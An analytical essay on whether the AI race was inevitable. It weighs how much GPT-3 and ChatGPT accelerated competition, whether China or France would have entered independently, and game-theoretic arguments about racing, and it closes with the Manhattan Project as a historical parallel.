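Historians of science have long collected cases of multiple discovery, in which people make the same discovery independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked whether progress depended on exceptional individuals. They listed 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by two or more people, including calculus and natural selection, and concluded that the existing state of knowledge mattered a great deal. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 cases he had studied with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 involved two people or groups, 51 involved three, 17 involved four, and the rest involved five or more.

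Merton suspected that even discoveries credited to one person had often been pursued independently by others, who tended to drop or change their work when they learned that somebody had beaten them. The same could be true in AI. A lab that was preparing its own 100-billion-parameter model in May 2020 would have had good reason to make it larger or different before publishing, and it would then have looked like an imitator.

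But a list of multiple discoveries cannot show how common they are. It leaves out discoveries that only one person made, and nobody can list those that people could have made but missed. The historian Derek de Solla Price dealt with this in 1963 by imagining 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples. On average, 184 apples are touched by exactly two men, 61 by three and 15 by four, which is close to Merton's counts. Another 368 are touched by nobody. In this model, a man who reaches for an apple has a 63 per cent chance that somebody else has reached for it too. If AI research worked the same way, each of OpenAI's discoveries would more likely than not have had another discoverer, but this would be far from certain.

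Many of the inventions that the lists count as the same are also only loosely alike. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in the 1960s that Ogburn and Thomas had often grouped different inventions under one name. Counting Meena and GPT-3 as one invention would be the same mistake. Both predicted text, but only GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples.

The intervals between independent discoveries of the same thing are more useful for judging timing. Merton found that about 20 per cent of the cases he studied fell within one year, while 34 per cent were spread over ten years or more. Researchers now read each other's papers within days, so the intervals in AI ought to be shorter than those of the seventeenth century. Even so, when somebody else would have made a discovery, they would often have made it several years later.

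### Estimates of the time gained

Cottier made the most careful estimate of how early GPT-3 was, combining three forecasts of when someone in early 2020 would have expected a model that used as much compute. The average trend in training compute gave June 2022, 25 months after the real date, and received 30 per cent of the weight. The upper range of the trend, where the most expensive models lie, gave July 2020, 2 months after the real date, and received 50 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent went to the view of a researcher who had trained large models and thought that GPT-3 had pushed other labs forward by about a year. The weighted average is about 11 months (0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12), with a 90 per cent range of 5 to 17.

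The range looks too narrow. The first forecast is an average of several trends, and GPT-3 came anywhere from 9 to 75 months ahead of trend, depending on which models one includes. Extrapolating a trend in compute also means assuming that somebody will keep paying for larger models, which is part of what is in dispute.

| Who | What came sooner | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier | GPT-3 | 11 months |
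| Cottier | Large language models at DeepMind and Google | 6 months (range 1 to 18) |
| A commenter on Manheim's timeline | AI in general by 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| Manheim | A model the size of GPT-4 | About 3 years |
| People worried about AI risk, in a 2023 discussion | AGI | About 5 years, or more than 10 |

The figures in the last row are for a larger change. They come from a discussion of how much the participants' own community had sped up AGI by helping to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those who thought the effect was large could argue that these labs had made it respectable to spend millions on training a general model and had created demand for better chips. One participant believed the labs had brought AGI about five years closer. Another had understood others to mean 10 to 40 years. A third saw only a 3 per cent chance that the effect was more than a decade. The main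 reason for doubting such a large effect was that, without the labs, computing would still have become cheap enough within ten years for somebody to try.

Companies don't always try an experiment once they can afford the computing. A large company could have afforded AlexNet's two graphics processors years before 2012, but none tried the experiment. But by 2020, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Facebook were all training language models with billions of parameters, and each new one worked better than the last. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked on such models, told Cottier that somebody else would "inevitably" have reached GPT-3's scale, although she could not guess when.

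A delay of one to three years fits this evidence best. It could hardly have been much less than a year, because most labs needed about that long even with OpenAI's paper to copy. A delay of more than five years would have required Google to keep spending large sums on chatbots without ever trying a much bigger one. A longer delay is a reasonable estimate if DeepMind and Anthropic had not existed either, or if nobody had believed in AGI, but the models of 2017 to 2020 provide little evidence about a world so different.

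### Whether a late starter would catch up

In Manheim's scenario, companies that start late catch up quickly by using newer chips. Chips would have kept improving for video games and other uses even without AI labs, and a late starter could also have skipped the intermediate model sizes. Someone who made this argument in the 2023 discussion thought that even a ten-year head start would bring AGI forward by less than four years.

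Suppose that training compute grows fourfold every year after GPT-3 in May 2020. A model with 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-3 then arrives after about 6.6 years, around the start of 2027. Suppose instead that a lab trains the equivalent of GPT-3 in May 2024 and increases its compute tenfold every year. It reaches the same point in May 2028, only 16 months later despite starting four years later. If its compute also grew fourfold a year, it would stay four years behind.

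Cheaper chips explain little of this catching up. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million. If the price of compute halves every two years, the late starter pays $3 million for the same run in 2024 and $7.5 billion for the much larger run in 2028. To get there, it has to increase its spending about sevenfold every year, while the lab that started in 2020 has to increase its spending less than threefold.

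Published knowledge would have helped with the cost too. *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (Cottier, 2022) found that the price of copying GPT-3 fell greatly in two years because of better processors, published methods and free software. Meta's final training run for its version cost about $1.7 million. But much of that knowledge came from people reacting to GPT-3, so a late starter in a world without it would have had less to build on. It would also have had to learn to run thousands of processors together without failures, which Cottier considered the biggest obstacle for other labs after the cost of compute. And chipmakers might have designed fewer products for AI if nobody had been buying them in bulk.

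The catch-up argument is therefore strongest when the delay is short and investors are eager. A company two years behind OpenAI's actual schedule could plausibly have made up most of the difference. But it would have had to persuade people to multiply their spending every year on a technology the public had not yet seen. Google, the company most likely to have built that technology, was reluctant to release its chatbots.

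## How much the release of ChatGPT changed

Google's reluctance ended soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, written for the release's third anniversary, expresses a common view that OpenAI "accidentally started an arms race". The release is a good test of this view because only a few people made the decision, and they nearly decided otherwise.

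### How OpenAI decided

A team at OpenAI began work on the chatbot early in 2022, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023). They wanted to improve a language model by having people talk to it, which would constantly show where it went wrong. But testers were unsure what to talk to it about. That autumn Altman and his colleagues shelved it and turned to chatbots for specialists, according to a Forbes article that Willison (2025) quotes. Those did not work well either, partly because OpenAI lacked the data to train them. In November, with image generators such as Stable Diffusion attracting great interest, OpenAI returned to the general chatbot.

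OpenAI's executives spent an entire meeting discussing whether to release ChatGPT. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, recalled that the company had few processors to spare and saw itself mainly as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. Altman favoured "just trying it", OODA Loop reports.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected much from ChatGPT. The day before the launch, Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to Business Insider. The Atlantic reported, in a passage that Willison (2023) reproduces, that some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, had not noticed the launch.

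OpenAI could easily have made a different choice. It had already shelved the chatbot once, and might have done so again if the specialist versions had produced somewhat better results. But The Atlantic also reported that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic had spread inside OpenAI before its leaders told staff to launch one within weeks. If that is right, OpenAI was already racing when it released ChatGPT, partly because of rumours about a product Anthropic had not released.

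### What rivals were holding back

Google had publicly described its chatbot, LaMDA, but had not let the public use it. In a talk published by STVP (2025), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company "messed up". He said it had not taken the transformer seriously enough to invest in the compute for scaling it, and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". Google also had more to lose than a start-up. Kahn reports that search brought in about 60 per cent of its revenue, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to search.

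It is hard to tell how long Google would have waited to release a chatbot without ChatGPT. At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" but was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", Entrepreneur reports. Dean was answering critics two weeks after ChatGPT had embarrassed the company, so he had reason to say that a product was coming. Before ChatGPT, when there was no such pressure, The Decoder wrote that it should be "only a matter of time" before Google sold its generative models. But this was an outsider's guess about a cloud service for businesses, which Google could have sold for years without giving the public a free chatbot.

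According to Anthropic's own account in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), written a few months after the events, the company trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research "rather than public deployments". It began to release Claude once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. The company said it did not want to speed up progress in AI and tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities.

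Amodei later described the motive more dramatically. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that by 2024 Amodei was saying he had wanted to avoid triggering a race. He thought he had probably been right, though it was "not totally clear-cut". According to NDTV, he told a podcast in 2026 that Anthropic had feared an "arms race" and had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by waiting, but "probably the world gained a few months". The earlier account is consistent with this, though it doesn't mention an arms race.

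His estimate is plausible. Anthropic could have released Claude between spring and autumn 2022, so its restraint delayed a public chatbot of that quality by three to six months at most. But the estimate assumes that a chatbot from an unknown company of about fifty people would have caused the same excitement, which is far from certain. Meta had opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, and Character.AI opened its own in September. Neither led Google to declare an emergency, as ChatGPT later did.

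### What followed, and what was already under way

| Date | Event | Under way before ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Google reportedly declares a "code red" | No |
| January 2023 | Microsoft commits up to $10 billion to OpenAI | Yes, in advanced talks by October |
| February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot Bard | Partly: it used LaMDA |
| February 2023 | Microsoft adds a chatbot to its search engine, Bing | Partly: it used GPT-4 |
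| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Yes, trained by August 2022 |
| March 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude | Partly: trained, but held back |
| April 2023 | Google merges Google Brain and DeepMind under Hassabis | Unclear |
| March to July 2023 | Moonshot, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek start | Unclear |

ChatGPT's effect is easiest to see at Google. Managers gave a team 100 days to build a competitor, according to Quartz's summary of Wired's interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. Sissie Hsiao, who ran the project, asked for "quality over speed, but fast" and compared the work to "sprinting a marathon". Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT's release (Fortune, 2023). Because a rival had gone first, Google hurried out a product it had considered too risky, which is racing in the strict sense. It could move so quickly only because it had already built LaMDA.

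The merger of Google's two AI groups left the world with one fewer frontier lab and concentrated Google's researchers and processors on a single family of models, Gemini. By the end of 2025, Gemini had improved so much that OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*.

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is a much weaker example of ChatGPT's influence. *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (SiliconANGLE, 2022) reported that the two companies were in "advanced talks" by 20 October 2022, almost six weeks before ChatGPT's release. According to Fortune (2023), documents sent to investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing a deal. Both companies had reasons to make a deal that were unrelated to ChatGPT's popularity. Kahn reports that OpenAI expected to lose $544.5 million in 2022 on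 revenue of under $30 million, and that Microsoft had tried and failed to hire a famous AI scientist and wanted to prove that it could compete.

ChatGPT may have made Microsoft's investment in OpenAI larger. Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups, reported after the release that OpenAI's appeal to investors had "exploded" and that Microsoft's investment could be quite large. But OpenAI's valuation rose less dramatically at first, from nearly $20 billion in 2021 to the roughly $29 billion under discussion in January 2023. Even the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed in total was only 15 per cent of its pre-tax profit for a year.

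The new labs are harder to assess. When Musk left OpenAI, he had talked of building his own competitor to Google, and he had the money and a grudge. But he did not start xAI until five years later, in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became famous. The timing suggests that ChatGPT's success, or his anger at it, moved him to act. In June 2023 the founders of Mistral raised €105 million about a month after starting the company, before they had a product. They were accomplished researchers who might have left DeepMind and Meta anyway, but it is hard to imagine investors paying so much for their plans a year earlier.

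Cohere, Anthropic, Character.AI and Inflection were all founded between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release. New labs were already appearing steadily, and ChatGPT probably increased their number and funding. The Chinese labs also had their own reasons.

### Investment before and after

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, reported that private investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times as much as in 2022. Private investment in AI as a whole fell that year. Investors seem to have both put in new money and moved money from other kinds of AI into the kind that ChatGPT had made famous. A few large deals can also dominate such a total. Microsoft alone committed up to $10 billion, though over several years.

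Growth in training compute shows no comparable jump. According to Anthropic, the compute used for the largest models was growing tenfold a year in the mid-2010s. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. On these figures, growth did not speed up after 2022, though it should have if ChatGPT had set off the rush to build larger models.

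The trend might not have continued without ChatGPT, however. Growth at a constant rate costs more every year. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, while Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that training a frontier model that year would cost about $1 billion and that the next generation might cost $10 billion. Companies could pay for GPT-3 as an experiment, but few would have spent $10 billion without evidence that customers wanted the result. ChatGPT provided that evidence. Its main effect on investment may have been to sustain an existing trend that would otherwise have ended for lack of money.

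A before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish these possibilities, because too many things changed at about the same time. OpenAI already had GPT-4, which was far better than the model behind ChatGPT and would have impressed investors when it came out. Stable Diffusion had shown the public what generative AI could do with pictures. Isolating ChatGPT's effect would require knowing what companies and investors had planned for 2023 before they saw it.

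### Ten more years in the lab

Hassabis has said that he would have kept AI in the lab for longer. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he said that if he could have built AGI in the research centre he had long wanted, it might have arrived ten years later. In the meantime, researchers would have used parts of the technology for particular purposes, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. "But then chatbots changed that," he said, because they turned language models into a commercial technology that companies could improve with engineering and money.

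He was comparing the real world with an ideal one, so the ten years do not measure the effect of OpenAI's decision. Without ChatGPT, Google would still have had shareholders, and Anthropic and OpenAI would still have wanted to build AGI. He also blamed chatbots in general, which would have worked whoever released one first, because transformers turned out to be surprisingly good at language.

Hassabis is also a competitor whom OpenAI overtook. A slower field would have suited DeepMind, which had doubted language models and was ahead in other areas. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that his response to ChatGPT was "This is war". Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission.

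Even so, some of what Hassabis did before ChatGPT supports him. DeepMind used AlphaFold to predict the structures of about 200 million proteins and gave them away, although he thought they would have been hugely valuable if kept secret. In September 2022 it also published a paper on its own chatbot, Sparrow, but did not release the chatbot to the public. Restraint was easier for DeepMind than for most labs because Google funded it, but these choices make it likely that Hassabis sincerely preferred a slower path. It is less clear that he could have kept Google on that path, since Brin's regrets suggest that others at the top of the company wanted to move faster.

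### A warning to the public

Some people think the release of ChatGPT did good because it showed everyone what was coming. In *The ChatGPT Moment*, the pseudonymous essayist kmoptimal imagines a world in which OpenAI never launched it. Progress is probably slower there, and fewer people lose their jobs to executives' enthusiasm for AI. But insurers, employers, police forces and armies still adopt the technology, while ordinary people never get to try it and discover its limits. AI then hits society "like a rogue wave". kmoptimal also thinks AI safety research would have had less money and prestige, because the danger would have seemed too abstract.

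Governments paid far more attention to AI after the release. In July 2023, Amodei warned American senators that AI could help people cause large-scale destruction within a few years. That November, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to a risk that had worried Amodei for years.

The counter-argument is that people would have become alarmed about AI anyway, but the labs might not have become rivals. If an equally impressive chatbot had appeared two years later, governments would have started to worry two years later, but the labs might also have been two years behind, leaving as much time between the warning and the danger. On this view, OpenAI deserves no credit for the warning, because it was also helping to bring the danger closer.

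Which side is right depends on what limits progress. Suppose nobody can build AGI until compute becomes cheap enough in 2035. Releasing a chatbot in 2022 instead of 2024 then gives the public thirteen years to prepare instead of eleven, without making AGI arrive any sooner. Now suppose AGI depends on discoveries, and the excitement about ChatGPT draws in enough researchers to make those discoveries two years sooner. If AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2035, it now arrives in 2033. The public still has eleven years to prepare, but safety researchers have two fewer years to work.

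The real world combines the two. Cheap compute matters, but so do researchers and investors, and ChatGPT attracted both. The argument that ChatGPT gave a useful warning is stronger if the alternative was a gradual introduction of AI rather than an equally sudden shock two years later. Google might have added a little more AI to its search engine and email every few months, and perhaps no single change would have alarmed people. ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 all came out within four months, which made the speed of progress hard to miss. But the race itself caused some of the speed that alarmed the public, so it would be wrong to count the alarm as a benefit without also counting the race as a drawback.

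### How much one release can explain

If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, the most likely trigger for the race would have been its next model, GPT-4. OpenAI would probably still have released GPT-4 in 2023, and Microsoft wanted to use OpenAI's models to compete with Google in search. A chatbot built on GPT-4 could have alarmed Google by the spring or summer of that year, about three to eight months later than ChatGPT did. If OpenAI had instead sold GPT-4 only to developers and businesses, and Anthropic had kept waiting for another company to release a chatbot first, the public race might have begun a year or two later than it did.

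The shorter delay is more likely because several companies already had good chatbots and OpenAI needed money. It would also have been hard to keep the appeal of a chatbot secret from the thousands of developers using OpenAI's models. But even a six-month delay could have changed who took part in the race. Musk might not have founded xAI in the same year, Mistral might have raised less, and Google might have had time to release LaMDA on its own terms.

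DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all existed before ChatGPT, so its release cannot be why there were several frontier labs. It had much more to do with when Google began to hurry, and it was part of the reason new labs raised money easily in 2023.

Company records could narrow the range of estimates. Google's plans for LaMDA from before 30 November 2022 would show whether it had set a date for a public product. Drafts of Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI from October 2022 and January 2023 would show how much ChatGPT added to the price. The minutes of OpenAI's meeting about the release could settle how much the rumours about Anthropic influenced the decision. The dates of companies' processor orders for 2023 would show how fast they had planned to grow before ChatGPT attracted a million users in five days.

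## Would other countries have entered without the American labs?

ChatGPT set off a rush to build chatbots in China too, even though OpenAI never offered it there. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, showed a rival called Ernie Bot in March 2023. Alibaba followed in April, and Moonshot and DeepSeek started the same year. These companies are weak evidence that many countries would have raced if they were only following OpenAI. But if they would have built such models anyway, countries could have competed regardless of what a few founders in California decided.

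The counterfactual is most useful if it removes OpenAI and Anthropic but keeps Google. Chinese researchers could then still have read about the transformer and watched DeepMind's programs win at Go. Removing Google too would change so much that nobody could trace the consequences.

### China's plans before ChatGPT

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) quoted the plan's aim "to build China's first-mover advantage" in *AGI*, a talk on racing and cooperation. China does not seem to have been copying the United States, which had not yet put forward its own strategy in April 2018 (Defense One, 2018).

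Chinese companies had moved earlier still. In December 2012, a few weeks after AlexNet's success, Baidu bid against Google, Microsoft and DeepMind for the company that Geoffrey Hinton had formed with the two students who built the network. Google won with an offer of $44 million, three years before OpenAI was founded.

China's 2017 AI plan is better evidence that the country wanted AI than that it wanted AGI. Officials hoped for a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and at the time that mostly meant products such as face recognition, medical imaging and self-driving cars. China could have met those goals without anyone training a large language model.

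Chinese groups were plainly able and willing to train very large language models about a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. Huawei published its 200-billion-parameter model in April 2021. Two months later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, presented Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The comparison favors Wu Dao, because it used only some of its parameters for each word. These Chinese groups had all read OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, however, and the Academy began the Wu Dao project a few months after that paper came out.

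The 2017 plan may have been partly a reaction to DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, which beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie, then the world's top player, in May 2017. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The State Council published its plan two months after Ke Jie lost, which is too soon for that match to have inspired it, but the 2016 match could have. The shock came from DeepMind, so it would have happened without OpenAI.

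### What Chinese labs took from abroad

Baidu's history is the best evidence that China would not have gone first. When its researchers published their study of scaling in 2017, more than two years before OpenAI's, Baidu had money, processors and a business that depended on understanding text. Yet it did not publish a model as large as GPT-3 until December 2021, four years after its study and 19 months after OpenAI had shown what such a model could do. Baidu's researchers did the study at the company's laboratory in Silicon Valley, so even that was not purely Chinese work.

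DeepSeek similarly relied on American publications. In January 2024, it wrote that the design of its first large language model largely followed that of LLaMA, Meta's open-weight model. Its models then improved quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* scored DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, at 94.1 on a combined scale, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier.

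A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI had shown the first such model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. DeepSeek had no paper to follow this time, and it published its own method. R1 is therefore much better evidence of independent ability than a copy of LLaMA would be. But DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's success that such a model could be built, and OpenAI suspected it of training on the output of OpenAI's models.

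American policy also shaped what Chinese labs could do. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines for making them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the idea that America is racing China, reports that fear of losing a race to AGI was part of the reason. The controls made it harder to train large models in China but gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own chips, a goal Beijing had already backed in 2014 by setting up a national fund for the chip industry.

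Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. If he was right, US export controls held back at least one lab that wanted to compete. But the controls were never a complete barrier, and the US government has applied them inconsistently. Rendall and colleagues point to its decision to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They think a government determined to win a race would hardly have allowed those sales.

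### What a seven-month gap can show

Epoch AI found that American organisations had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, and always by between four and 14. The two countries look closer in the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, where the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). But the size of a lead in scores depends on the test's scale, and even a small lead can take months to close. The Index also lists 50 leading models from American organisations and 30 from Chinese ones, while China produced more of the most prominent research papers.

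Neither figure measures how long Chinese labs would have taken alone. A lab that can copy its rivals catches up when it either learns their method or finds its own, so the gap we observe is the shorter of those two times. An average gap of seven months implies that Chinese labs working alone would typically have needed at least seven months, but the actual time could have been eight months or twenty years.

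The gap shows that China has the engineers, data and money to build frontier models once somebody has demonstrated that it is worthwhile. This supports the claim that several countries would have competed after a breakthrough anywhere, but not that China would have made the breakthrough. Baidu's four-year wait suggests that without OpenAI, China would more likely have followed Google, perhaps one to three years later than it followed OpenAI.

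### France and the countries that did not enter

*Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the American think tank CNAS, counted more than a dozen governments that had announced national AI initiatives by early 2019. A 2020 survey, which Rendall and colleagues cite, found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries. The wish to enter was common, as the structural argument predicts, but very few of these projects ever trained a frontier model.

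France was better equipped to enter than most countries. Its government announced €1.5 billion for AI in 2018, and in 2022 an international team used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion, which suggests that the team was trying to match it.

Mistral went further with private money. Its founders had learned to build large models at the Paris offices of Google DeepMind and Meta, and two of them had worked on Meta's LLaMA. In December 2023, eight months after starting the company, they released Mixtral, an open-weight model that seemed to put GPT-4's abilities within reach of open developers. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's next models then moved well ahead again.

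Without the American companies, France would still have had excellent mathematicians, but Mistral's founders would have lacked their training and the example that persuaded investors to fund their plans. Mistral is therefore good evidence that knowledge crosses borders easily, but not that a French lab would have appeared by itself. China's labs are more independent, because they had a large home market closed to American chatbots and a government that wanted local suppliers.

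### Whether talk of a race creates one

Other researchers share Rendall and colleagues' fear that Americans could talk China into a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of a real race from those of merely talking about one, and warned that even the talk could raise the risk of conflict and encourage people to neglect safety. But they also cited China's announcement of its ambitions as a real change in strategy.

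Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He argued that the story of a race between America and China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". In his view, the people promoting it were almost all Westerners, and many stood to gain from investment or looser regulation. He saw the real race to AGI as one between companies, most of them American.

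One early example supports his suspicion about motives. According to Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2017, OpenAI's founders were looking for far more money than donors would give them.

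Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out four assumptions behind the advice that America should race:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI, while competitors do not, will be able to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security and prosperity therefore depend on who gets it.
4. Some rival is already racing, or probably will.

They first grant all four and argue that racing is still too dangerous, because it leaves less time for safety research and makes nuclear war more likely. They then dispute two of the four. They doubt that AGI would bring domination, because that might require a very long lead, and a rival could steal the model, copy it from its output or sabotage the project. China's record of catching up within months supports their doubts. An article in Lawfare makes a similar point about business, arguing that AI products have few of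 the network effects that keep a first mover ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing in 2025, also deny that anyone was racing to AGI at the time. Governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many labs gave their models away. They illustrate the choice with a game between two countries. The numbers only rank how good each outcome is for the country that is deciding.

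| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, according to people who favour racing | 3 | 0 |
| Race, according to people who favour racing | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 0 |
| Race, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 1 |

On the numbers that favour racing, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. On the revised numbers, it gains nothing by racing if the rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if the rival races. So even the revised numbers favour racing if there is any chance that the rival will race and the country can't change that chance.

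The argument therefore depends on whether racing provokes the rival. Suppose the rival has a 20 per cent chance of racing if the country holds back. Holding back is then worth 2.4 on average (0.8 × 3). Racing is worth 2.6 if it leaves the rival's chance at 20 per cent, but only 2.0 if it raises that chance to 50 per cent. The two choices are equal if racing raises it to 30 per cent. If the rival is 80 per cent likely to race anyway, racing is the better choice on these numbers, however much it provokes the rival.

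American officials have tended to treat China as that kind of rival. On 8 September 2026, as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called for restraint, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If China pulled ahead in AI, he added, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Bessent could be right that China would refuse to pause even if it is not racing to AGI, because a government that wants AI in its factories and hospitals has reason to keep developing it.

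### What Chinese leaders have said

China's leaders did respond to ChatGPT. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence" and to its risks. The Chinese term is vaguer than AGI, and Transformer suggests "general-purpose artificial intelligence" as a closer translation. The government's main AI programme, AI+, aims to spread AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI.

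Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and they found no sign of a Manhattan Project to build it. At a conference in Shanghai that July, Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for governing AI that called for "global solidarity" in keeping it safe and controllable. Governments can secretly act against their public statements, so spending is better evidence. Transformer found no concerted attempt to gather the country's compute in one place, which a state project to build AGI would need. The Chinese lab Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

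Other evidence fits this view less well. In early 2025 Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry over five years, and Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Companies can race even if their government does not, as American companies did for years.

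China's caution may also reflect limited resources rather than a preference. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scaling would make little sense for Chinese labs because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the main reason, they might race as soon as they could get the chips. China's behavior under export controls is therefore a poor guide to what it would do without them.

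The case that China is not racing also comes from fewer independent sources than the number of publications suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the article in The Wire China and the research on which Transformer's history is based. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite him for their evidence about China, and they also wrote the later paper with Rendall. These publications largely repeat the same argument, though it may still be right.

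Talk of a race may help provoke one. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns that China might act pre-emptively if it took the threat of Western domination seriously. By March 2026, Americans had been talking about a race for nearly nine years, and Beijing's official plans still mentioned AGI only cautiously. This counts against the strong version of the idea that talk of a race creates one, though a delayed reaction remains possible. A Chinese participant at the Shanghai conference complained that America's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

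Talk of a race with China had clearer effects in the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI money grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Fear of a race with China helped weaken restraints on American companies, whether or not China was racing.

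### The race against a German atomic bomb

The best-known case of a race that continued after the rival had stopped is the American effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany. It began with Leo Szilard, the physicist to whom Amodei has compared himself. Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years. In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and they soon published the result. Szilard, a Jewish refugee from Hitler's Europe, feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt.

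Roosevelt did not approve a large effort until October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of America's national income.

Germany started its own uranium research in 1939, but in June 1942 its leaders decided against a full bomb programme. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists advising him thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the project would have taken materials and workers from other weapons. German scientists kept working on a small reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. By the time Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved one that December, the Americans were well ahead and Germany had already given up the race.

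The Allies learned this only in November 1944, when the Alsos intelligence mission captured a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project because he feared a German bomb, left by the end of the year. Almost nobody else left. He later recalled that some colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work, while others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan. The army had also spent heavily on factories that were about to produce enough uranium and plutonium. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested the bomb in July and used it on two Japanese cities in August.

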